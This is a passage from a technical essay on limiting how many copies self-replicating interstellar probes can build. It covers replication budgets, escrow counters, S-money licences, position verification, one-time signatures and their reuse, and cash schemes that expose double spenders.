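|---|---|---|---|
| The issuer gives A a budget of 7 | A 7 | 0 | 7 |
| A builds B and gives it 3 | A 3, B 3 | 1 | 7 |
| A builds C and gives it 1 | A 1, B 3, C 1 | 2 | 7 |
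| B builds D and gives it 1 | A 1, B 1, C 1, D 1 | 3 | 7 |
| A, B, C and D build one daughter each | all 0 | 7 | 7 |

Once B has left, A and B never need to contact each other. If C crashed before building anything, the family would make six copies instead of seven.

If each daughter inherits the whole counter instead of a share of it, the same number allows many more probes. In the simpler version of Ellery's tail of memory cells, a parent removes one cell from its tail for each daughter it builds and gives the daughter a tail of the same shortened length. Seven cells would allow 128 probes, and each extra cell would double that total. A budget of seven allows only eight probes, plus one for each unit added. If the parent doesn't shorten its own tail, the tail limits the number of generations but not the number of daughters each parent can build.

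A budget also takes little memory. A 37-bit number can hold Wiley's 100 billion replications for the whole Galaxy, whereas separate licences would need 100 billion signed messages.

### Escrow and bounded counters

Database designers invented this kind of division so that users would not have to wait for one another. Before *The Escrow Transactional Method* (O'Neil, 1986), a database usually locked an entire record, such as a warehouse's stock of some item, until one user's transaction finished. O'Neil's method sets aside only the amount that the transaction may need and leaves the rest available. Before promising an amount, the system checks that it could still complete every transaction it has already promised, in any order, even if users cancelled some of them.

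The name comes from banking, where an escrow account holds money for a particular purpose. O'Neil gives the example of a company making a deal on several continents over unreliable communication links. The company would move the necessary sum into a special account and carry on with its other business, rather than freeze its main account until the deal was complete. If a revolution or hurricane cut off one of the sites, only that sum would be stuck.

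In *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015) applied the idea to databases with copies in several data centres. In their example, a counter starts at 40 and must not fall below 10, so there are 30 rights, each permitting a subtraction of one. If three data centres hold ten rights each, each can subtract up to ten without contacting the others. A data centre that runs low can request more rights from another.

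Each data centre keeps a table of the rights that all the data centres have created, transferred and used, but it can change only its own entries. Its record of the rights it has used or transferred is therefore always up to date. Its table may not yet show rights that other data centres have sent to it, so it may underestimate how many rights it holds, but it can't overestimate them.

The tables store running totals, so a parent can safely repeat a message any number of times. Suppose a parent has transferred four units to a distant daughter and now transfers six more. Its message gives the new total, ten. The daughter raises its entry from four to ten and gains six units. If the same message arrives again, the entry stays at ten. If the earlier message giving a total of four arrives late, the daughter keeps the larger number.

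Balegas and colleagues tested their "bounded counter" in three Amazon data centres, two in the United States and one in Europe, with round trips of about 80 to 160 milliseconds between them. They compared it with an ordinary replicated counter that started at 6,000. Users of the ordinary counter checked that the value was positive before subtracting, but together they still subtracted too much, and the excess grew with the number of users. The bounded counter never passed its limit. When traffic was light, its operations took only about two milliseconds longer than the ordinary counter's. A few operations took much longer because a data centre had to fetch more rights, which happened more often as the total ran out.

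Between stars, fetching more rights takes years or decades, so a poor initial division does much more harm. The tests also assumed that computers might crash but would not break the rules.

### Why a single owner needs no agreement

In *The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency*, Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2019) proved more generally that a payment system in which each account has one owner can prevent double spending without consensus. Consensus is the task of getting several computers, each with its own proposal, to settle on the same one. A system's consensus number is the largest number of computers that could always reach consensus using that system and some memory that all of them can read and write. Guerraoui and colleagues built the payment system from such shared memory alone, which shows that its consensus number is 1.

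Only the owner can take money out of the account, so the owner alone decides the order of outgoing payments. Others can only add money, so an owner who has not heard about an incoming payment may spend less than the account holds but never more, as in the bounded counter. A replication budget is such an account, with the probe as its owner.

If up to *k* computers can withdraw from the same account, the consensus number rises to *k*. For example, two computers can reach consensus using a shared account that holds four units. Each computer writes down its proposal, then computer 1 tries to withdraw three units and computer 2 tries to withdraw two. Only one can succeed, because the withdrawals total five. If one unit remains, computer 1 succeeded, and if two remain, computer 2 did. Both computers can therefore read the balance and adopt the winner's proposal. Two probes at different stars that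 shared one budget would need this kind of agreement, so the parent should divide the budget before they separate.

Single ownership is not enough if owners may cheat. Suppose a dishonest parent with three units left signs separate grants of two units to two daughters and numbers both as its fifth transfer. Each daughter sees a correct signature and a plausible history. To prevent this, Guerraoui and colleagues use secure broadcast, which ensures that all honest participants see the same transfers from each owner in the same order. In one version, the sender shows each transfer to everyone and waits for signed acknowledgements from more than two thirds of the participants. Honest participants never acknowledge two different transfers from the same sender with the same number.

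Two groups that each contain more than two thirds of the participants must have more than a third in common. If fewer than a third are dishonest, at least one honest participant belongs to both groups, so the two grants cannot both collect enough acknowledgements. A participant that tries to cheat this way can block its own account, but it can't spend the same money twice. In a preliminary test with up to 100 computers, the system processed 1.5 to 6 times as many payments as one based on consensus.

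For probes, the acknowledgements bring back much of the delay that budgets were meant to avoid. If a family were spread evenly through a sphere with a radius of 100 light-years, a probe at the centre would need about 175 years to hear back from two thirds of it. A probe at the edge, where most new construction would happen, would wait longer. Cheats could also build extra probes to supply acknowledgements, so the family would have to agree on which probes count.

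The alternative is to rely on each parent's verifier to deduct every grant and never return to an earlier balance. Budgets then need no messages beyond the grant itself, but if someone rolls a verifier back to an earlier balance, it can grant the same units repeatedly.

### Budgets lost with dead probes

When a probe is lost, the unused budget for its future descendants is lost too. A budget of 8,191 is enough for one probe's family to double for 13 generations, with each parent deducting one unit for its daughter and splitting the rest equally with it. If every daughter has a 10 per cent chance of failing on the way to its star, and probes never fail after that, the number of working probes grows on average by a factor of 1.9 per generation instead of 2. The family then ends up with about 4,200 working probes instead of 8,192.

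A parent can avoid most of this loss by keeping the daughter's share until the daughter reports its arrival. At a distance of ten light-years, the report and the grant together take 20 years, which is short compared with the 500 years of preparation in Freitas's design. Only the daughter's own unit is then at risk during the flight. If the family eventually uses the whole budget, about 7,400 probes will work. Because the parent is always one step away, this exchange takes no longer as the family spreads, unlike an exchange with the issuer. However, the parent has to survive until the daughter arrives.

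The parent can't safely take back a grant from a daughter that falls silent. The system by Balegas and colleagues can recover the rights of a data centre that fails permanently, because the other data centres have a record of what it held. That works if people can confirm the data centre is gone. A silent probe may only have a broken transmitter, so reissuing its units carries the same risk as replacing the licences in a verifier chip that may still work. The units can return to the family only if the daughter's verifier deducts them and signs a transfer back.

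### Money that follows one path

Budgets let a probe choose where to build. A licence can instead fix the place, with or without specifying which probe builds there. In *S-money*, Kent (2019) worked out how to do this for money, with financial markets in mind, where even the time light takes to cross the Earth can matter.

Kent starts with a digital token, a secret string of data that the issuer has agreed to exchange for something of value. If the user presents copies at two places before a signal can pass between them, the issuer's agents accept both, just as two isolated verifiers accept the same licence. Kent considers cross-checking between agents too slow for fast global markets, let alone interstellar ones.

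Kent's simplest remedy is "fixed path" money, in which the issuer has an agent at every point of an agreed network. Each point is a particular place at a particular time.

1. At point P, the user receives the token and tells the issuer's agent where it should be valid next, for example at Q.
2. The issuer's agent at P sends this choice to the issuer's agent at Q, who will not accept the token without it.
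3. At Q, the user can either present the token or name another point, R.
4. If the user names R, the agent at Q sends word to the agent at R and confirms that the token came to Q from P.
5. When the user finally presents the token, the local agent checks the string and the chain of confirmations leading to that point.

The user can name only one next point at each step, so the token has only one valid path and can never be valid at two places that cannot signal each other. A copy sent anywhere else is invalid. The disadvantages are that the issuer knows in advance where the user will use the token, and that the user must choose each destination before leaving the previous point.

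### Letting several places decide together

S-money removes the need for a fixed path. In Kent's scheme, the user's agents make statements at many points, and the issuer's agents pass these on. An agreed rule then uses the statements to determine at most one place where the token is valid. In one example, the user's agents report a number, such as a share price, from points all over the Earth. Once light has had time to travel between opposite sides of the globe, the token becomes valid wherever the number was highest. By then every issuer agent has the same numbers, so they all reach the same answer. If the highest number is tied, the token is valid nowhere.

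Probes could use this to choose between stars. Suppose stars H, A and B form a triangle with sides of ten light-years. A licence is waiting at H, and probes at A and B have surveyed their stars for metals. With a fixed path, the surveys take ten years to reach H, and the choice made there takes another ten years to reach the chosen star. With S-money, the verifiers at A and B each sign one survey result and send it directly to the other. After ten years both know which star is richer, and only the verifier there accepts the licence. The rule must be set beforehand, and each verifier must sign only one result.

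Kent also describes tokens that the user can divide. One might be worth 10 credits at a single market, or up to 7 credits in total at as many as three markets on the same continent. A licence could allow ten daughters at one star or seven spread over three neighbouring stars, which would combine a budget with a choice of destinations.

Some versions of S-money use quantum states to hide the user's choice from the issuer. Jiang, Kent and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental practical quantum tokens with transaction time advantage*, tested one between two sites 51.6 kilometres apart in China. A transaction took 304 microseconds, about 40 microseconds less than cross-checking would take even with signals travelling in a straight line at the speed of light. The token is faster because it needs only a one-way message about the user's choice, while cross-checking needs a round trip. They calculated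 that a cheat would have at most a one in 180 million chance of using the token at both sites.

Jiang and colleagues note that ordinary data can also prevent forgery and allow immediate acceptance if the user announces the place in advance. The only drawback is that the user loses privacy. An issuer of replication licences would normally want to know where its probes are building, so fixed-path licences don't need the quantum version.

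### A licence for one star

With a fixed path, a parent probe at star P with a licence for one copy would choose a destination, star Q. Its verifier would permanently record the choice and sign a statement that the licence is valid only at Q. The parent's system would send this statement to Q at the speed of light, and the daughter probe would follow. If the daughter travels ten light-years at a tenth of the speed of light, the statement arrives 90 years before the probe.

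Kent's scheme assumes that the issuer already has an agent at Q to receive the signal. An unvisited star has no agent, so the signal passes by unreceived. The parent could delay the transmission by 90 years so that it arrives with the daughter, but it is easier for the daughter to carry the statement on board. The daughter's verifier then takes the place of the issuer's agent. Because the statement is signed, carrying it is as safe as receiving it by radio. Sending it separately is useful only if the parent assigns the licence after the daughter has left.

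The scheme still depends on the parent's verifier naming only one star. Kent assumes that the issuer's agents trust one another completely. If the verifier at P signed one statement for Q and another for R, the verifiers at both stars would accept the licence.

The issuer can avoid relying on parents by naming the stars itself before launch. It could sign one catalogue that allows, say, two copies to be built at each listed star, and give the whole catalogue to every probe. Copying the catalogue would not authorise extra probes, because each entry is valid at only one star. At 100 bytes per entry, a catalogue of the roughly 400,000 stars within 295 light-years of the Sun would be 40 megabytes. The total could never exceed two copies per star, and no verifier would need a message from another star. But each verifier would need to know where it was, and probes at the same star would have to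 share that star's allowance.

Naming a star instead of a chip also makes it easier to replace a lost probe. If a daughter fails on the way to Q, its parent can send another to use the same catalogue entry. Building the replacement would still use up an allowance at the parent's star.

### How a probe can prove where it is

An honest verifier can work out its location from the stars. In *A Demonstration of Interstellar Navigation Using New Horizons*, Lauer, Munro and colleagues (2025) used pictures that NASA's New Horizons spacecraft took in 2020 of two of the nearest stars, Proxima Centauri and Wolf 359. From the spacecraft, 47 astronomical units away, both stars appeared in slightly different positions than they do from Earth. They combined the two positions with a three-dimensional map of nearby stars and located the spacecraft to within 0.44 astronomical units. A verifier would need much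 less accuracy to tell which star it had reached.

The pictures establish the location only if they show the real sky. Someone who controls the probe could show the camera a false sky or feed invented images to the verifier. Designers could seal the camera and the verifier in the same tamper-resistant unit, but someone could still put a screen in front of the lens.

Other probes could check the location from outside. In position verification, two or more verifiers send timed messages towards the claimed place, and the device there must combine them and reply at once. According to *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices* (2026), two cheats can pass such a test without either being there. They sit on the line between the verifiers, one on each side of the claimed place. Each copies the passing message and sends the copy to the other, then both work out the answer and reply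 to the nearer verifier in time.

*Breaking the Bounded Entanglement Barrier for Quantum Position Verification* (2026) recounts a proof that no scheme using only ordinary data can withstand this attack. Quantum messages make the attack harder because a cheat can keep a quantum state or send it on, but not both, as *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (2010) explains. The same paper shows that cheats can still defeat any quantum scheme if they prepare and share enough entanglement (a quantum link between particles) beforehand. *Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States* (2026) reports a complete quantum test that verified a location to within 75 metres.

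These proofs concern tests in which location is the only credential. If the probe has a private key that nobody can extract from its chip, ordinary signals work better, because a cheat elsewhere cannot sign the reply. Suppose a neighbouring star ten light-years away sends a random number and receives the chip's signature on it just over 20 years later. The chip must be within slightly more than ten light-years of that star. Several neighbours could together narrow down its position and send confirmation. The whole exchange would take about 30 years.

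This fails at the edge of the settled region, where licences matter most. A chip can make itself seem farther away by delaying its reply, but not closer. Verifiers on all sides of a star would catch a chip that was somewhere else, because it would be too far from at least one of them. But a newly reached star usually has settled neighbours on only one side, so a probe that had stopped short of it could delay its replies and appear to be there.

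An issuer that trusts the chip's key could instead name the chip in the licence and not check its location. Naming a star is therefore most useful if the issuer wants to limit how much is built at each star, or to let replacement probes use an existing licence.

### Two probes at one star

If two probes reach the same star with the same licence, they share an account. Guerraoui and colleagues' result implies that the two must agree on which of them uses the licence, but that no probe elsewhere needs to take part. In *CryptoConcurrency* (2022), a design for payments from shared accounts, the owners of an account likewise reach consensus among themselves. Signals cross a planetary system in hours, so even many rounds of messages would take little time compared with centuries of construction.

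The agreement procedure that Guerraoui and colleagues suggest is safe if more than two thirds of the owners are honest, so four probes could tolerate one cheat, but two or three could not tolerate any. *CryptoConcurrency* assumes that the owners of an account trust one another and offers none of them any guarantees if one is corrupt.

A simpler arrangement is for the first probe to arrive to keep the star's licence record. Later probes request permission from it, and it can transfer part of the remaining allowance to them. If a later probe gets no reply, it cannot tell why. The first probe may never have arrived, it may have used the licence before it broke down, or its operator may be hiding it. The later probe can search the system for a factory or another probe, but finding neither does not prove that the licence is unused. A strict verifier would therefore have to keep replication locked,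 so one failed record-keeper could permanently prevent replication at that star.

The issuer can avoid the problem by naming both a star and a chip in each licence. Probes at the same star then have nothing to share, but a replacement probe can no longer use the licence of the one it replaces.

### Changing the plan

A parent that divides its licences in advance must do so before it knows what its daughters will find. It might split its budget equally between two daughters, and one might then find a planetary system full of metal while the other finds very little. The second daughter can transfer its spare units to the first, but if the two stars are 20 light-years apart, the transfer takes 20 years, and the second daughter must first learn that the units are needed. A parent that keeps part of the budget in reserve can respond to such news, but the reserve goes unused in the meantime and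 is lost if the parent fails.

A licence for one star is less flexible. If the daughter finds nothing to build with at Q, Kent's rules let its verifier sign a statement that names R as the next star and marks the licence as no longer valid at Q. The daughter then has to fly to R or send the statement to a probe already there. The parent can't make this change from a distance, because the daughter may already have used the licence at Q. The parent would have to ask the daughter's verifier to give up the licence and wait for a signed reply, which takes 20 years at ten light-years.

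Kent suggests adding more points to the network so that the user can make each choice later. A daughter probe's onboard verifier could serve as a moving point, which would let the probe change its destination during the flight. This works only if no other verifier can accept the same licence in the meantime, so the licence must name the probe's chip until the probe reaches a star.

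## What one-time signatures do and do not limit

A replication budget is safe only if the parent's verifier signs each grant once, and a fixed-path licence is safe only if the verifier names one star. One-time signatures do not enforce either condition, nor do they make a licence work only once. The textbook *Cryptography* explains that "one-time" means a key may sign one message, while anyone can verify the signature any number of times. The limit on signing is only a safety warning, because nothing stops the key's owner from signing again.

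### Building a signature from a hash function

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport invented the simplest one-time signature scheme in the 1970s. It needs only a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The hash function SHA-256, which turns any message into a 256-bit digest, is a common choice. An issuer could sign a licence as follows.

1. The issuer draws 256 pairs of random numbers, each 32 bytes long. These 512 numbers are the private key, and they take up 16 kilobytes.
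2. The issuer hashes each number separately. The 512 hashes are the public key, which every probe carries.
3. To sign a licence, the issuer computes its digest and reveals one number from each pair, the first if the matching bit of the digest is 0 and the second if it is 1. The 256 revealed numbers are the signature, which takes up 8 kilobytes.
4. A verifier computes the same digest, hashes the revealed numbers and compares the results with the matching hashes in the public key.

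If *x*<sub>*i*,0</sub> and *x*<sub>*i*,1</sub> are the numbers in pair *i*, the signature on a digest with bits *d*<sub>1</sub>, *d*<sub>2</sub>, …, *d*<sub>256</sub> is

*x*<sub>1,*d*<sub>1</sub></sub>, *x*<sub>2,*d*<sub>2</sub></sub>, …, *x*<sub>256,*d*<sub>256</sub></sub>.

The numbers must be long and random, or a thief could guess them and check each guess against the public key. Altering the licence changes about half the bits of its digest, so a forger would need roughly 128 numbers that the issuer never revealed.

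Step 4 uses only the licence, the signature and the public key, just like the check in the simplest licensing scheme. The revealed numbers always have the same hashes, so a copied licence passes at every star. To prevent this, a one-time signature needs the same additions as any other signature, such as a nonce, a named chip or a counter.

### What a second signature gives away

Signing a second message with the same key reveals more of the private key. *Intuitive Understanding of Quantum Computation and Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2020) gives an example with two-bit messages and a private key made of two pairs of numbers. Signing 00 reveals the first number in each pair, and signing 11 reveals the second. Anyone who has seen both signatures knows the whole private key and can also sign 01 and 10.

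*Using Hash-Based Signatures to Bootstrap Quantum Key Distribution* (2011) states that an outsider can sign a new digest if each of its bits matches the bit in the same position of at least one digest the owner has already signed.

With 256-bit digests, this is much harder than the small example suggests. Two unrelated digests differ in about half their bits. After two signatures, both numbers are therefore public in about 128 positions, while one number is still secret in each of the other 128. A forger can keep changing some unimportant detail of a false licence until its digest has the right bit in all those 128 positions, which takes about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts. Each further signature halves the number of positions that still protect the key. After *k* signatures, a forger needs about

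2<sup>256/2<sup>*k*−1</sup></sup>

attempts. The table shows how long this would take at a billion attempts per second.

| Messages signed | Positions with a number still secret | Attempts needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 2<sup>256</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>60</sup> years |
| 2 | 128 | 2<sup>128</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> years |
| 3 | 64 | 2<sup>64</sup> | 585 years |
| 4 | 32 | 2<sup>32</sup> | 4 seconds |

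These values are typical, but they vary with the pair of messages signed. For about 95 per cent of pairs, between 112 and 144 positions still protect the key after the second signature. Averaged over all possible pairs, the forger's chance of success per attempt is (3/4)<sup>256</sup>, or about 2<sup>−106</sup>. This is higher than 2<sup>−128</sup> because a few unlucky pairs reveal much more than usual. A large quantum computer would need only about the square root of the number of attempts in the table.

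Reusing a key thus weakens it gradually but does not block the second licence. A verifier accepts that licence because all 256 numbers match the public key. The weakening is also a poor deterrent. The owner already has the whole private key and does not need to forge signatures, so only outsiders gain, since they may eventually be able to sign in the owner's name. That would worry the owner of a bank account, but an operator who wants extra probes might not mind if strangers authorised more.

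### Shorter signatures and keys for many messages

Lamport's signatures are long, and the Winternitz scheme shortens them by signing several bits at a time, as Cooper, Apon and colleagues (2020) explain in *Recommendation for Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes*, from the US standards agency NIST. In one version, the signer writes the digest as 64 digits in base 16 and draws one secret number for each. Hashing a secret 15 times gives the matching public value. To sign the digit 6, the signer hashes that digit's secret six times and reveals the result. The verifier hashes it nine more times and checks that the final result matches the public value.

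Anyone could hash the revealed value once more and turn the 6 into a 7. To prevent this, the signer subtracts each digit from 15, adds up the results and signs this checksum too. For the short digest 63F1E90B, the checksum is 9 + 12 + 0 + 14 + 1 + 6 + 15 + 4 = 61, or 3D in base 16. Raising a digit of the digest lowers the checksum, and a forger cannot sign a lower checksum without reversing the hash function. A full SHA-256 digest needs three checksum digits, so the signature contains 67 values and is 2,144 bytes long, about a quarter as long as Lamport's.

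The shorter signatures make reuse more dangerous. Fluhrer (2023), in *Oops, I did it again revisited; another look at reusing one-time signatures*, calculated how much work a forger would need after seeing the signatures on two random messages, and repeated this for many pairs. In the strongest version, with 256-bit digests in base 16, only 1.4 per cent of pairs left the forger with at least 2<sup>80</sup> attempts. In base 256, which gives shorter signatures, about a fifth of pairs left 2<sup>40</sup> or fewer, which would take under 20 minutes at a billion per second. The work varies because two very different digests reveal much more than two similar ones. An earlier analysis had treated the checksum as independent of the digest. Fluhrer corrected this and found that reused keys are usually somewhat stronger than that analysis had estimated, but still weak enough for practical forgery.

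A signer with many messages needs many one-time keys. Two standard schemes, XMSS and LMS, combine the keys in a hash tree like the one that protects Sarmenta and colleagues' counters. The final hash is the public key for all the one-time keys. Each signature includes the number of the one-time key that made it and the other hashes needed to recompute the final hash. The largest LMS tree that NIST allows has 25 levels and holds about 34 million one-time keys.

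A tree with eight one-time keys lets its owner sign eight messages safely, but it does not limit the owner to eight licences. The owner can use each key to sign a second message, and verifiers will accept it, so the owner may sign far more messages than is safe.

An issuer might still want such a scheme because it should stay secure for a long time. Cooper and colleagues warn that large quantum computers would break every method in the then-current Digital Signature Standard, but experts expect hash functions to survive. They recommend XMSS and LMS mainly for equipment that will be in use for decades and whose signature-checking software is hard to replace. A probe that relies for thousands of years on the public key it carried at launch is an extreme example of such equipment.

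### Keeping track of used keys

Because reusing a one-time key is so damaging, NIST requires signers to follow rules much like those for a licence counter. The signing device must advance to the next key and save the new position in permanent memory before it releases a signature. The device must also be tamper-resistant and never export the private keys, even in encrypted form.

Cooper and colleagues point out that a saved position may not reach permanent storage immediately, because many operating systems first hold new data in temporary memory. A power cut during that interval can erase the new position after the device has already released the signature. They suggest choosing each key with a hardware monotonic counter, if the device has one.

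The export ban also makes backups difficult, because all the unused keys on a device are lost if it fails. After feedback about this, NIST reported in *Stateful Hash-Based Signatures HBS* that it was working on a revision that would allow export with safeguards. In *Hash-based Signatures*, draft guidance for internet engineers, Wiggers (2026) warns that restored backups and cloned machines can cause key reuse, as they can with digital wallets. One precaution is to divide the unused keys into separate blocks, like a replication budget, so that no two devices hold the same key.

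Wiggers also notes that verifiers keep no record of used keys and have to trust the signer. A verifier that could see every signature the signer had issued could easily find a repeated key number, but an isolated probe has only the signatures it carries. One-time signatures therefore need a protected counter to be safe and cannot replace it.

### A chain of custody for licences

One-time keys are more useful for recording who holds a licence. A signer can include a new public key in a signed message and use the matching private key to sign the next message. *Using Hash-Based Signatures to Bootstrap Quantum Key Distribution* suggests this as a way to restart a failed exchange. Repeating the step produces a chain in which each key authenticates the next. Cryptographers call this Naor–Yung chaining, and vd Linde, in *Post quantum blockchain using one time signature chains*, uses it to build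 a signature scheme for blockchains.

The next key in a licence can belong to a different probe. Suppose probe A has a licence for one copy, number 7, which its daughter B is to use at another star.

1. The issuer signs licence 7 and names A's one-time public key, *K*<sub>A</sub>, as its holder.
2. B's verifier generates a one-time key pair and gives A the public key, *K*<sub>B</sub>.
3. A's verifier signs a message that transfers licence 7 to *K*<sub>B</sub>.
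4. At the new star, B's verifier checks the issuer's signature and A's signature. It also recomputes *K*<sub>B</sub> from its own secret numbers to confirm that it is the rightful holder. It cannot do this by signing a random number, as an ordinary hardware key would, because that would use up the one-time key.
5. B makes a verifier chip for the new probe, C, which generates the key *K*<sub>C</sub>. B's verifier signs a message that assigns the licence to *K*<sub>C</sub> and marks it as used, and then unlocks construction.

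The licence can change hands without any message to the issuer, and copies of it don't work in probes that lack B's private key. Each transfer adds a Winternitz signature and a hash of the next public key, which together take up only 2,176 bytes. A licence passed along a line of 5,000 probes, spanning 50,000 light-years in steps of ten, would accumulate about 11 megabytes.

If A also transfers licence 7 to another daughter, D, the chain forks. B and D each carry a valid chain, so both verifiers accept. But anyone who obtains both chains can prove to anybody with the issuer's public key that *K*<sub>A</sub> signed transfers of one licence to two successors. The proof does not depend on clocks or on which transfer came first. An outsider who has seen only one transfer cannot frame A, because forging a second is practically impossible.

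Sending the same transfer twice does not create a fork, because both copies name the same successor. But A should store the finished signature and resend it rather than sign again, since NIST forbids reusing a one-time key even for the same message. Cooper and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker can exploit repeated signing by causing errors in the signing device.

Chains of one-time keys could also expose cheating with budgets. Each grant would name the key for the parent's next grant, so only the parent's fifth key could sign its fifth grant. If a parent promised the same units to two daughters and numbered both grants as its fifth, it would have to sign both with that key, and the two signed grants together would prove the fraud.

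An ordinary signature key could provide the same proof if the rules allowed it to name only one successor. In some other schemes, a second signature also exposes the signer's private key or name.

### Forks that nobody sees

A fork is evidence only once somebody has seen both branches. If B and D fly ten light-years in opposite directions, each needs at least 20 years to receive the other's chain, and both can start building before then.

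The evidence can also point to the wrong probe. A dishonest parent could itself generate the key pair for *K*<sub>B</sub> and install the same private key in two daughters. It would sign only one transfer, so its own part of the chain would look honest. The chain would fork later, when the two daughters assigned the licence to different new probes, and the daughters would appear to have cheated. If the parent had also arranged for both new probes to have the same key, there would be no fork, because the two chains would be identical and look like one chain sent twice.

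Two signed transfers of the same licence prove that *K*<sub>A</sub> signed twice, but not why. If A transfers the licence a second time by accident, because it restored an old backup, the signatures are as incriminating as they would be for fraud.

### Why a classical key can always sign again

No refinement of these schemes can stop the key's holder from signing a second time while the private key is ordinary data.

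1. Before signing anything, the holder copies the private key to another computer, along with the signing program, its counters and any other data it uses.
2. The original computer signs a transfer of the licence to B. The key is unused, so the signature is valid.
3. The other computer signs a transfer to D. It is in exactly the state that the original was in before step 2, so its signature must be valid too.

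The program could erase the key after signing, but it would erase only its own copy. Encrypting the key or disguising it inside the program would not help, because the holder can copy the whole program without understanding it. The security proofs for one-time signatures still hold, but they cover only outsiders who have seen one signature and do not have the private key, and do not limit what the key's owner can do.

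The argument assumes that the holder can sign without help and can copy everything needed for signing. A designer could instead require another party to take part in every signature. That party could refuse to help a second time, but it would have to be close enough to answer, as a registry would. Putting the key in a tamper-resistant chip prevents copying for as long as the owner cannot break into the chip. The chip's counter then enforces the limit, so the signature scheme could be an ordinary one. A one-shot signature would instead use a quantum key that nobody can copy and that signing destroys.

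## Detecting reuse after it has happened

Any of the safeguards so far can fail. A counter may roll back, or a parent may sign two transfers of one licence, and verifiers at two stars will then accept the same permission. An issuer that can't rule out such reuse will still want to detect it and identify the probe responsible. Hand-over chains provide evidence for this by naming every holder. Designers of digital cash had a harder task, because they wanted to identify cheats without identifying anyone else.

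### A coin that names whoever spends it twice

*Untraceable Electronic Cash* (Chaum, Fiat and Naor, presented 1988, published 1990) describes a coin that shops can accept without contacting the bank. The customer splits an account number into pairs of shares and builds them into the coin. A single share looks random, but the two shares of a pair together give the account number.

Suppose the account number is 1011 in binary and the coin has three pairs of shares. The customer picks each left share at random and computes the right share as left ⊕ 1011, where ⊕ (XOR) compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ.

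| Pair | Left share | Right share | First shop asks for | Second shop asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0110 | 1101 | left | left |
| 2 | 1100 | 0111 | right | left |
| 3 | 0001 | 1010 | left | right |

Each shop chooses left or right at random for every pair. The first shop receives 0110, 0111 and 0001, which reveal nothing about the account, and later passes them to the bank. If the customer spends a copy of the coin at the second shop, that shop receives 0110, 1100 and 1010. Once it passes these on, the bank has both shares of pairs 2 and 3, and computes 0111 ⊕ 1100 = 1011 and 0001 ⊕ 1010 = 1011.

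The customer escapes only if both shops make the same choice for every pair. With *k* pairs, the chance is

2<sup>−*k*</sup>,

which is one in eight for three pairs and about one in a million for 20. (Chaum and colleagues use *k* for twice the number of pairs, so in their notation the chance is 2<sup>−*k*/2</sup>.)

To keep customers anonymous, the bank signs each coin without seeing its contents, so a customer could try to put in a false account number. The bank therefore asks for 2*k* pairs, twice as many as it needs, opens a random half and signs the rest. Finney's *Detecting Double Spending* explains that if a customer falsifies only a few pairs, the others still contain the real number, and if the customer falsifies many, the bank will probably find one. False pairs never improve a cheat's chance of escape. If *j* pairs are false, the chance that the bank opens none of them is at most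 2<sup>−*j*</sup>. The two shops must then still make the same choices on the *k* − *j* genuine pairs, so the overall chance of escape is at most 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, the same as with no false pairs.

Chaum and colleagues deal with two other kinds of fraud. A customer could tell a dishonest second shop what the first shop received, and both shops could send the bank the same shares. The bank would know that one shop was lying but not which, and it could not trace the customer. To prevent this, the bank can give every shop its own fixed pattern of choices, any two of which differ in many places. The bank could also frame a customer, since it knows the customer's account number. In a revised version, the customer adds secret random numbers to the pairs and signs a commitment to them. The bank can prove fraud only by producing more of these numbers than it saw when it opened half the pairs.

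For a licence, the verifier at the new star would take the shop's place. The licence would need more than 20 pairs, because with only 20 an operator could restart the verifier about a million times until its choices matched those of an earlier verifier. With 128 pairs, this would be infeasible. A licence seldom needs to hide its holder's name, so the method could be more useful for hiding a secret the holder would not want exposed, such as a private key.

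### Signatures that give away the signing key

*Double-authentication-preventing signatures* (Poettering and Stebila, 2015) describes a scheme in which the signer divides each statement into a subject and a message. For a licence, the subject could be "licence 7" and the message "assigned to the chip with key *Q*". If the signer ever assigns licence 7 to another chip, anyone who sees both signatures can work out the signer's private key.

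1. The signer multiplies two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes the product *n*. The primes are the private key.
2. To sign, the signer hashes the subject to obtain a list of 160 numbers. Each has two essentially different square roots modulo *n* (that is, counting only remainders after division by *n*), and only someone who knows *p* and *q* can find them.
3. The signer hashes the subject and message together into 160 bits. Each bit determines which of the two roots the signer reveals for the corresponding number.
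4. A different message about the same subject uses the same 160 numbers but different bits, so the second signature reveals some of the other roots.

A small example shows how two roots can reveal the secret primes. Let *n* = 77, which is 7 × 11, and let one of the numbers be 4. Its roots include 2 and 9, because 9<sup>2</sup> is 81, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 77. If one signature reveals 2 and another reveals 9, anyone can compute 9 − 2 = 7 and 9 + 2 = 11, the two secret primes. With larger numbers, the difference and the sum each share one prime with *n*, which a computer can find quickly.

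Signing a second, different message with the same key reveals the whole key at once in this scheme, whereas reusing one of Lamport's one-time keys weakens it gradually. As with hand-over chains, sending the same signature twice is harmless, but installing one private key in two daughter probes goes undetected.

Poettering and Stebila had certificate authorities in mind, the organisations that vouch for which key belongs to which website. A government might order an authority to issue a false certificate for a site the government wants to impersonate. With these signatures, the authority could reply that using the false certificate would let the victim issue certificates in the authority's name. This penalty is severe because the authority's business depends on its key.

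Exposing a cheat's private key is a less effective penalty for a probe. Anyone who learns a parent's private key can assign the parent's remaining licences, and verifiers that have not heard about the fraud will accept them, so the penalty could let strangers build even more probes. The issuer could give each key authority over only one licence, but then a cheat would lose almost nothing when the key became public.

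The exposed key is still compact evidence. With a 1,024-bit *n*, each signature takes about 20 kilobytes, but a prime factor of *n* takes only 64 bytes, and anyone can check it with a single division. The factor shows that verifiers should stop trusting the key, but it doesn't show which licence the probe reused.

An accident such as restoring a backup can expose an honest signer's key, so Poettering and Stebila tell signers to keep a protected list of the subjects they have signed. They also sketch a milder version in which a second signature reveals only half of another key, giving everyone time to move to a new signer. Both versions assume that the signer chose *n* properly. A cheating probe might choose it badly on purpose, so a probe should have to prove that *n* has the right form when it registers its key. Even then, a large quantum computer could factor *n* without a second signature.

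### Tracing as a backup for secure hardware

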